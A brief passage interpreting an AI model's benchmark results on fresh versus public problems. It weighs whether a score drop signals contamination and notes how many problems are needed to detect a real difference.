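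The fresh problems are the best guide to what she wants to know. They seem to be harder than the public ones, because the old model's score also fell, from 76% to 71%. The new model's score fell by 8 points, 3 more than the old one's, but a difference that small could be chance, so it is not good evidence of contamination. The new model probably solves about 74% of problems like these in this harness, and its lead over the old model is small and uncertain. If the new model costs much more, she should try both on problems from her own work before switching. With 100 such problems, she could reliably detect only a difference of about 12 points.
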